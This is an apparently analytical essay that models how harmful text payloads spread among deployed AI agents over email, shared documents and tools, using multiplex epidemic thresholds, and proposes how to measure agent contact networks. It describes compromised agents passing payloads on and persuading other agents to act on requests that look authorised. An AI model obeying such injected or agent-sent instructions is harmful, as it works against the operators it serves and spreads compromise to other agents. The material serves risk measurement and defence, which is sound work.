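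In *Multiple routes transmitted epidemics on multiplex networks*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2013) found the same effect in simulations with 2,000 nodes and two Poisson layers. Each layer alone had a threshold of about 0.17, but outbreaks affected an average of 30% of the nodes when the transmission probability was 0.12 in both layers.

The two numbers can no longer simply be added if only some agents use both channels. Suppose every agent has mail but only a fraction α use shared documents, and those that do have the same document contacts as before. By the formula from Yağan and colleagues, an outbreak then requires α × 0.42 > 0.12, so about 29% of agents must use shared documents.

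Merging the layers into one network can hide the risk of a large outbreak. In one of Yağan and colleagues' examples, 20% of nodes belong to the second layer, and the layers' branching numbers are 0.6 and 0.8. The two-layer formula gives 1.03, above the outbreak threshold of 1, but the ordinary formula applied to the merged network gives 0.89. The results differ because members of the second layer have more links than other nodes and are linked to one another through that layer, while the ordinary formula treats those links as randomly placed. Hackett and colleagues show that merging gives the right threshold in some cases, such as two independent Poisson layers with the same transmissibility.

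### Why one layer often dominates

A second channel can double the average number of contacts per agent while barely changing the threshold. Suppose the mail layer is the earlier network, in which 99% of agents have 3 links and 1% have 103. Adding an independent Poisson layer of documents, with a mean of 4 contacts and the same transmissibility, lowers the threshold only from 0.036 to 0.035. If the mail layer had also been Poisson with a mean of 4, adding the document layer would have halved the threshold, from 0.25 to 0.125.

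The matrix entry for spread within the mail layer contains ⟨k²⟩, which is large because the layer has hubs. If the layers are independent, the entries for crossing between them contain only mean degrees. A payload that moves from mail to documents usually reaches agents with few mail contacts, so this route adds little to the spread through the mail hubs.

*Modeling Epidemics on Multiplex Networks* (Rozan, Simoy and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding the layers' separate branching numbers as a simple approximation of the combined number when degrees vary little. Here the sum would overstate it by about 12%.

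Cozzo, Baños and colleagues (2013), in *Contact-based Social Contagion in Multiplex Networks*, studied when one layer dominates another in a model that allows reinfection. A person can be active in one layer and silent in another, and a separate rate governs how the contagion crosses between that person's accounts. In a test with 10,000 nodes per layer and power-law exponents of 2.3 and 3.0, the first layer set the threshold for the whole system, even when crossing was as likely as passing to a neighbour. The weaker layer also became active at infection rates that it couldn't have sustained alone. When the two layers were about equally strong, neither dominated, and the combined threshold was lower than either layer's own.

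Which layer dominates also depends on how often its members use it. In the same example, the better-connected layer could stop being dominant if its members made fewer than 32 contacts per time step. An agent may send ten emails a day but update a ticket tracker every minute, so a list of its contacts isn't enough to tell which channel matters more.

### When few agents use both channels

Buono, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues (2013), in *Epidemics in partially overlapped multiplex networks*, consider two equally large layers that share only a fraction q of their members, chosen at random. Nodes can be infected once, and the transmissibility is the same in both layers. For Poisson layers with mean degrees of 6 and 4, their formula gives:

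| Share of each layer's members also in the other | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.167 |
| 10% | 0.164 |
| 50% | 0.131 |
| All | 0.100 |

When the layers share almost no members, the threshold equals that of the better-connected layer. If that layer has a power-law tail with an exponent between 2 and 3 and no cutoff, the threshold is zero for any value of q.

Buono and colleagues conclude that even a few shared members give the weaker layer the stronger layer's epidemic threshold. This is correct in their model, but the weaker layer can still have very few cases. Hackett and colleagues simulated two Poisson layers with mean degrees of 3 and 9, in which only 100 of 100,000 nodes belonged to both. In theory, an epidemic at a transmissibility of 0.2 would reach about 73% of the stronger layer, including about 73 of the shared nodes. Those nodes would then cause only about 110 further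 cases among the weaker layer's 50,000 members. On its own, the weaker layer has an epidemic only if transmissibility exceeds about a third.

*Epidemics on Interconnected Networks* (2012) uses the term "mixed phase" for a similar state, in which only one of two linked networks has an epidemic. Saumell-Mendiola, Serrano and Boguñá (2012), in *Epidemic spreading on interconnected networks*, found no such phase in a model with reinfection, because new cases keep reaching the second network from the first. A company whose agents can be reinfected might therefore have to clear up a few stray cases every week rather than just once.

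### Hubs in both channels

The bridging agents in these examples had ordinary numbers of contacts. An agent with many contacts in both layers lowers the threshold much more, because the crossing entries contain the product k_m k_d. Suppose mail and documents each have the uneven degrees described above, with 1% of agents having 103 links. With the same number of links, the threshold is about 0.031 if the two sets of hubs are unrelated, but 0.018 if the same agents are the hubs in both layers.

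The effect is usually smaller without hubs. In *Correlated multiplexity and connectivity of multiplex random networks*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2011) calculated the mean degree at which two equal Poisson layers join a sizeable share of nodes into one connected group. Each layer needs a mean degree of 0.5 if the layers are unrelated, and 0.84 if the best-connected nodes in one are the worst-connected in the other. If every node has the same degree in both layers, any mean degree above zero is enough, because a node reached through one layer always has a link in the other. But this last result assumes that every link transmits. With an average of three contacts per layer, matching the degrees lowers the critical transmissibility only from 1/6 to 1/7.

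Positive correlation seems to be common. *Measuring and modelling correlations in multiplex networks* (2014) reports that in real networks few nodes are active in many layers, but a node's activity in one layer is very often correlated with its activity in another. A busy project assistant, for example, would plausibly have both a full mailbox and many shared documents. Zhao and colleagues found that positive correlation lowers the threshold but makes outbreaks somewhat smaller, because nodes with few links in both layers are hard to reach.

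Links between separate groups of agents can have the same effect. Saumell-Mendiola and colleagues modelled two linked networks with different members, which could stand for two companies whose agents also write to each other. They showed that an infection can persist even when neither network, nor the links between them, could sustain it alone.

In the main example, each network has an exponential degree distribution with a mean of 10. If both run at 80% of their own threshold, the condition implies that the infection persists once each node has an average of about 6.2 randomly placed links to the other network. If nodes with more internal links also have proportionally more external ones, an average of 2.4 is enough. Two companies could therefore reduce their joint risk by keeping their busiest internal agents off external mail, without cutting the total amount of contact. In simulations,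 the infection needed somewhat more links to persist than the theory predicted, because the theory doesn't account for the fact that a newly infected node's infector is usually still infected.

### The same pairs in both channels

Two agents that email each other may also share documents. The second channel spreads a payload less than a channel to a different agent would, because it leads to an agent the payload could already reach. If the channels act independently, the combined chance of transmission is 1 − (1 − T_m)(1 − T_d), where T_m and T_d are the chances of transmission through email and shared documents.

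Suppose each agent has an average of ten contacts, all reachable through both channels, with T_m = 0.07 and T_d = 0.06. The combined chance of transmission to each contact is 12.6%, so the branching number is 1.26, compared with 1.3 if the two channels reached separate sets of ten contacts. Overlap reduces the branching number only slightly because both channels rarely succeed at once. With T = 0.5 in each channel, the reduction would be a quarter. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues found in their simulations that overlap had almost no effect on the threshold.

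Independence is doubtful for agents, since the same model reads both channels. If an agent that resists a payload in its mail always resists it in a document too, the second channel adds nothing, the branching number is 0.7, and the outbreak dies out. Overlap could therefore matter little or determine whether the outbreak dies out, depending on whether a second exposure carries an independent chance of infection.

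Overlap can also help a payload spread. *Effect of overlap on spreading dynamics on multiplex networks* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) models people who become infected only if they have an infected neighbour in each of two layers, as when someone believes a rumour after hearing it from both family and colleagues. If the layers overlap completely, one infected neighbour counts in both, and the share of people infected rises gradually from zero as the infection rate increases. With less overlap, over a range of infection rates, an outbreak that starts with 2% of people infected dies out but one that starts with 98% persists.

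A company might likewise tell its agents to act on a request only if a document confirms it. That would give little protection if the agent that sent the request can also edit the document.

### Changes of format

A payload that arrives by email has to change form before it can spread through a ticket tracker. The agent may summarise it or shorten it to fit a title field. An instruction to "reply to everyone on this thread" also can't be followed in a spreadsheet. *Dynamical processes and emergent behaviors in multiplex networks* (2026), a review, represents this kind of obstacle as the extra effort a user needs to switch channels.

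In the matrix, a change of format multiplies B by the chance that the payload survives the move from mail to documents, and C by the chance that it survives the move back. With the Poisson layers at 0.7 and 0.6, the payload can spread if the product of those two chances exceeds 0.29, so surviving 54% of moves each way is enough. Some payloads can survive this kind of move, since those tested by Papadopoulos and colleagues spread through both conversations and saved files. Both of those channels were plain text, however, and a form with fixed fields would probably be harder to get through.

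Because only the product matters, blocking one direction is enough in this example. If a payload can move from mail to documents but never back, the largest eigenvalue is 0.7. A company could do this by preventing any agent that reads shared documents from sending mail. That would rule out one of the more useful agents, the assistant that answers mail by looking things up in company documents.

Agents with mail, file and tool access join these layers, and a small number of them can be enough. If 1% of agents use both channels and have ten times the average number of contacts in each, they contribute as much to ⟨k_m k_d⟩ as if every agent had average contacts in both. Recording how many contacts each agent has in every channel would therefore be more useful than counting the agents with access to several channels. The number of tool servers an agent can connect to is a poor substitute, because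 one server can offer both mail and file tools, while ten servers may all be private calculators, which add no contacts.

### A financial model with a layer of persuasion

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) applies the two-layer idea to a fleet of AI agents. Nagaraj works at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and Lee at the Federal Reserve Board, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their views.

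In the first, technical layer, an attacker who compromises one agent can reach others through shared credentials, a shared tool or an exposed connection. Each agent has an average of c such links, and a compromise crosses each link with probability q. In the second layer, a compromised agent sends another agent a request that looks authorised. If the second agent accepts, it acts with its own legitimate permissions. Each agent can address c′ others on average, and each recipient accepts with probability p.

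Nagaraj and Lee assume that the two layers are independent random networks, and that links and attempts succeed or fail independently. They also assume that an affected agent spreads the harm through both layers, however it was affected. The combined branching number is then cq + c′p. A technical layer with cq = 0.8 is safe alone. Adding c′p = 0.4 brings the total to 1.2, and an outbreak that takes off reaches 31% of the fleet. With c′p = 0.8, it reaches 64%.

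Dividing the technical network into isolated segments may then fail to contain an outbreak. If c′p is above 1, the harm can spread across the fleet through persuasion alone, however many technical segments there are. Controls on credentials and tools lower c and q, and limiting which agents can address one another lowers c′. Lowering p would require agents to have ways to tell their operator's instructions from another agent's text, and to avoid treating another agent's request as if it carried the operator's authority.

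The result depends heavily on the assumption that affected agents spread harm through both layers. An agent persuaded to make a payment, for example, has no stolen credentials to pass on. If persuaded agents can only persuade others, crossing works in one direction, and the branching number is the larger of cq and c′p. The example with 0.8 and 0.4 would then be safe. Nagaraj and Lee present this alternative but think the sum is often right in a shared workspace, where the harmful action may be to write something that other agents read. They recommend the sum for supervision because it gives an earlier warning.

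Nagaraj and Lee assumed these layers rather than measured them, and they call all their numbers illustrative. Their random networks have no large hubs, and because the layers are independent, no agents are systematically well connected in both. The model therefore leaves out the two features that lower a threshold most, so in a real fleet the sum could be either too low or too high.

They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee (2025) as a sign that p is not negligible. Hansen and Lee swapped the colours that labelled good and bad financial news, and about a quarter of the language models' trading decisions became outright errors, though the stated probabilities didn't change. The experiment shows that presentation can sway a model, but it doesn't measure how often one agent obeys another.

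Nagaraj and Lee also suggest that a persuasive request may work on many different models, while a technical exploit often works on only one implementation. If so, running a mixture of models would protect less against persuasion than against exploits. They leave the question open, and models differed widely in the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, which gives some reason for doubt.

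## Data that could reveal the contact network of deployed agents

Nagaraj and Lee assumed values for the contact numbers in their model. Measuring these numbers in a real fleet would require counting the agents that write to each resource (w) and read it (r), and the resources that each agent reads (x) and writes to (y).

A study needs both read and write counts for each resource and each agent, because the threshold for spread depends on whether the most-read resources are also the most-written, and whether the agents that read most also write most. These counts show only opportunities for transmission, so the study also has to establish whether and when one agent's text enters another agent's context. An agent that last read a page on Monday can't have picked up text that another agent added on Tuesday.

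### Who holds the records

| Source | Who holds it | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail logs | Employer or mail provider | Writes, account identity | Whether an agent, a person or nobody read the message |
| File-permission records | Employer or storage provider | Permissions, account identity | Whether anyone used them |
| Retrieval logs | Operator of the index | Reads, often the query and documents | Often who wrote each document |
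| MCP gateway logs | Operator of the gateway | Reads and writes through tools, sometimes content | Tools that agents reach another way |
| Agent traces | Operator of the agent | Reads, writes, agent identity, sometimes content | Other operators' agents |
| Package downloads | Package stores | Installations | All four counts |
| Registry listings | Tool directories | Which tools exist | All four counts |
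| Web logs with signed requests | Site owner or its network provider | Page requests, posts, the signer's identity | Unsigned agents, readers of cached copies |
| Public platforms | The platform, and anyone who collects its pages | Writes, content, account names | Silent readers |
| Incident releases | Investigators | Writes and content, sometimes reads | Ordinary behaviour |

Most of these sources are better at showing who wrote something than who read it. Agent traces are the main exception, and METR used them to follow some messages on the package-store board to the agents that read them. But a trace covers only one operator's agents. If one company's agent posts on a public page and another company's agent reads it, each company's traces record only what its own agent did.

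### What counts as one agent

Counting agents requires a rule for telling them apart, and standards for this are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), including whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task. The NIST paper received over 600 formal responses, and a project to demonstrate agent identification was still being planned, according to the notice for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In August, the US government had no unified way to identify agents across its agencies, as intelligence official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

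Whether agents are logged under fixed or temporary identities could greatly change the contact network that the records show. Suppose an assistant handles 50 tasks a day, each in a different project folder. If every task has its own identity, the records show 50 agents that use one folder each, and a payload appears unable to leave the folder where it starts. If the assistant has a fixed identity, the records show one agent that connects all 50 folders. The fixed identity is the right one for mapping contact if the assistant carries memories from task to task, while temporary identities are right if each task starts with a clean context.

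On the web, the main proposal is for agents to sign their requests. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a draft standard from a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force. An agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address, and the agent signs each request with a matching private key. A site that verifies the signature can recognise that web address on later visits, even if the provider changes its keys.

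Signed requests would make web logs much more useful, but they wouldn't supply r. If a provider signs for 100,000 agents with keys from one address, it looks like a single visitor. A signature also doesn't prove who operates the agent, and an agent can move to a new address or send unsigned requests.

Counting the agents that write posts is also difficult because the basic signature covers the name of the site but not the text of the post. Anyone who intercepts the signature could reuse it on the same site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. They also describe how an agent can sign the text, which a study of writing would need agents to do.

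Counting all automated visits would be worse than counting only signed ones. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify were for AI training. Those crawlers collect text for future models, so their visits don't expose a working agent to the page.

### What a trace can follow

A trace is a record of the steps an agent took, such as its searches and tool calls. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that sets common formats for monitoring software, has defined fields for agents. Its *Gen AI* page lists fields for the agent's identifier, the data source, the retrieved documents, the inputs and results of tool calls, and the full messages sent to the model. An operator that recorded all of these could see nearly everything that entered an agent's context.

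Many operators will not record the content of messages, search queries and tool results, which OpenTelemetry warns may contain sensitive information. Document identifiers are less revealing and are enough to count the agents that read each document.

Two gaps matter more for a contact network. None of the listed fields records who wrote a retrieved document. The identifier for a data source is also meant to be the one the agent's own system uses, not the external store's, so two operators may record the same database under different names. If 1,000 agents read and write one board but half of them record it under another name, the data appear to show two boards with 500 readers each, and the estimated number of readers per write is half the true number.

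The formats are also unfinished. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they moved to a separate repository in June and had no official release as of 21 August.

Work on following a request from one program to the next has made more progress. The July changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2026) includes a convention for attaching trace identifiers to messages, which lets an operator match an agent's tool call to the server's record of it. Some Model Context Protocol software already used this convention, and documenting it should keep other developers from adopting incompatible versions. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability*, a proposal for systems that run on Kubernetes, would also pass along identifiers for the agent and the user who authorized it.

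However, these identifiers follow a request, and a payload may remain in a document long after the request has ended. If agent A edits a page on Monday and agent B opens it on Thursday, their traces normally share no identifier. The store could link them by saving A's identifier with the edit and returning it to B with the text. B's trace would then show whose text B had read.

### Possible and actual contacts

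Configuration files can show where contact is possible before any agent runs. Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, who ran the container test described earlier, also inspected the published settings of 14 deployments used to evaluate agents. The deployments came from 15 public code repositories and included coding, browser and mobile agents. The researchers looked for unintended paths between runs that were supposed to be separate, and tested five communication mechanisms or isolation controls on their own machines.

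Whether separate runs could affect each other depended on the deployment's settings. Some deployments put runs on the same network or gave them accounts in the same application. Others gave each run its own network or a fresh copy of the data. In one deployment, separate attempts at a task used different names for their results but shared a workspace, so one attempt could overwrite another's files. In the earlier test, changing one network setting closed the path between the two containers without stopping the receiving container from running commands.

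The same benchmark could be isolated in one laboratory but have open paths in another. Wu and colleagues chose deployments to suit their question rather than at random, so the share with open paths can't be generalised. They distinguish possible contacts, which the settings allow, from actual contacts, in which an agent reads another's text.

Permission records can show far more contact between agents than usage logs do. Suppose 1,000 agents are allowed to read and edit a company folder, but in a typical week only 12 read it and three write to it. The permission record would give 1,000 readers per write, while the usage log would give 12.

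Logs of actual writes are the better record if a payload spreads through an agent's ordinary writing, while write permissions are better if the payload tells the agent to write wherever it can. In both cases, the payload reaches only the agents that actually read the folder. A cautious estimate would therefore combine permitted writes with actual reads.

### What a sample leaves out

Even perfect logs would cover only some of the world's agents, and part of a network can look quite different from the whole. Stumpf, Wiuf and May (2005), in *Subnets of scale-free networks are not scale-free*, studied samples that include each node with the same probability p and only the links between sampled nodes. A sampled node with 100 links in the full network keeps about 100p of them.

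If the full network's degrees follow a Poisson or exponential distribution, the sample's degrees do too, with a lower mean, but a power law changes shape. With an exponent of 2 and a 10% sample, the sampling equations imply that 79% of sampled nodes have no visible links. Of the rest, 74% have exactly one, compared with 61% in the full network. The far tail keeps its exponent, but a small sample has few nodes there. For this reason, *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* compares its samples only above a minimum degree.

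The threshold T_c is easier to recover from a random sample of this kind than the shape of the degree distribution. Whatever that distribution is, sampling multiplies ⟨k⟩ by p and ⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩ by p². The formula for T_c therefore gives 1/p times the true value, and multiplying the result by p corrects the error. In the earlier network, where 1% of agents have 103 links and the rest have three, the true threshold is 0.036, and a large 10% sample would give about 0.36.

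This correction fails for a single company's log, which isn't a random sample. *Sampling properties of random graphs* draws the same distinction between random and regional samples. Suppose a company runs 1,000 of the world's million agents, and one of them has 40 contacts inside the company and 400 outside, but the log shows only the 40. Treating the company's agents as a random sample would scale the 40 up to 40,000, when the true number is 440. The company would do better to count outside addresses separately, even if it can't see what happens beyond them.

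Lee, Kim and Jeong, in *Statistical properties of sampled networks*, found that three ways of sampling the same networks biased estimates of their properties differently. A published threshold is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers describe how they chose the agents.

A sample can miss rare hubs even when the data include every link of each sampled agent. In the same example, a random sample of 50 agents has a 61% chance of containing no hub. Every agent in it would then have three links, and the estimated threshold would be 0.5, about 14 times too high. A sample needs about 300 agents to have a 95% chance of including at least one hub. If the data also omit some links, a sampled hub appears to have fewer links than it really does. *Estimation of global network statistics from incomplete data* (2014) finds that in networks with few large hubs, the highest observed degree is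 roughly the true one multiplied by the sampled fraction.

Sampling write links is much more efficient than sampling resources. In the earlier case, 99% of resources have five users and 1% have 505. A random sample of 50 resources would include none of the large ones 61% of the time. But the large ones hold about half of the links, so a random sample of 50 write links would almost always include at least one link to them. The average number of readers over the sampled links also estimates ⟨wr⟩/⟨w⟩, which is used to calculate the branching number. Similarly, sampling read links at random and averaging the number of resources each reader writes to estimates ⟨xy⟩/⟨x⟩.

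### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need cooperation from many organisations, with deployments ranging from perhaps a hundred agents to a million, and from some of the services their agents share. One part of the study would count links, and another would follow text along them.

For the counts, each participant would record which agents read and write which resources, and when, over several weeks. Each agent would keep the same identifier for as long as its memory lasts. Participants would also need common identifiers for outside resources, so that they could match two companies' records of the same public page. They could create these identifiers by scrambling the addresses with a shared secret key, which would hide the addresses from outsiders.

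Few companies would publish such records, but the formula requires only the totals of w, x, wr and xy, which each participant could calculate privately and release for each channel. A coarse table of how many resources have each combination of w and r would help show whether a few hubs dominate. Participants should also release the totals with the few largest resources left out.

Totals can still reveal something about individual agents. Differential privacy addresses this by adding enough random noise to mask any one agent's contribution. On a board that 10,000 agents read and write, removing one agent changes wr by about 20,000 out of 100 million. Noise of roughly that size would protect the agent reasonably well and alter the board's total by only about 0.02%. Hiding the board itself would take noise about as large as its whole contribution, which would make the estimate useless. Participants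 would have to accept that the figures might reveal the existence of a very large board, though the study could pool their figures so that nobody could tell whose board it was.

In the second part, researchers would choose a random sample of the agents' ordinary writes and add a harmless marker to each, a unique 20-digit number with no meaning. Participants' software would check which other agents' contexts the number entered, and whether those agents wrote it anywhere else. A repeated number would be better evidence of contact than repeated advice, because two agents might think of the same advice separately but almost certainly wouldn't invent the same number.

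A marker should contain no instruction, so it would measure only contact and ordinary copying. Even if no agent copied the marker, a payload with instructions might still spread. Agents that summarise a document may drop a reference number while keeping the ideas around it, so some markers could be invented project names, which are more likely to survive a summary.

The number of markers matters because most writes may reach very few agents. Suppose one write in 1,000 reaches 10,000 agents and the rest reach two. The true average is about 12, but 1,000 random markers would have a 37% chance of missing every large case, which would give an average of two. With 3,000 markers, that chance falls to 5%. The researchers could also use the counts to place extra markers in the busiest resources, and give those results less weight when calculating the average.

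When a marker enters an agent's context, the researchers should also mark what that agent writes next and count the other agents that read it before a typical cleanup would have taken place. The average of this count is the number of onward contacts. Measuring it directly avoids assuming that agents are connected at random, because the count can leave out repeat readings and agents that had already seen the original marker. The count also includes moves between channels, such as from a document to mail.

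Researchers should test live payloads in an isolated copy of the measured network, where they could estimate how often agents act on a payload and pass it on. Wu and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would vary the network, the starting point and the agents' defences, and record which text each session read and what the session did next.

### Results for and against a near-zero threshold

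As in the earlier estimates, the threshold is 1 divided by the average number of onward contacts if each contact is equally likely to become affected and pass the payload on.

The clearest evidence for a threshold that approaches zero would be an average number of onward contacts that keeps rising with deployment size, for example from 20 in deployments of 1,000 agents to 200 in deployments of a million. The agent-only theory predicts roughly this tenfold rise for a power law with an exponent of 2.5. The evidence would be stronger if the rise remained after excluding the few largest resources, and if the markers showed that agents read what others write in the hubs.

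If onward contacts stayed near 20 at every size, that would count against it, even if the number of readers per resource had a very heavy tail. It would also count against it if agents rarely wrote to the most-read resources, or if markers on the busiest boards reached few contexts because each agent saw only the latest posts.

Smaller random samples from one large organisation can't replace data from deployments of different sizes. Sampling 10% of agents cuts onward contacts to about a tenth under any degree distribution, so the number of onward contacts would appear to grow with size even in a network without hubs.

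A third possible result is that the number of onward contacts is high but doesn't grow as more agents are deployed elsewhere, for example on a board that a fixed group of agents reads in full. The threshold would then be low enough to matter to that group but wouldn't approach zero.
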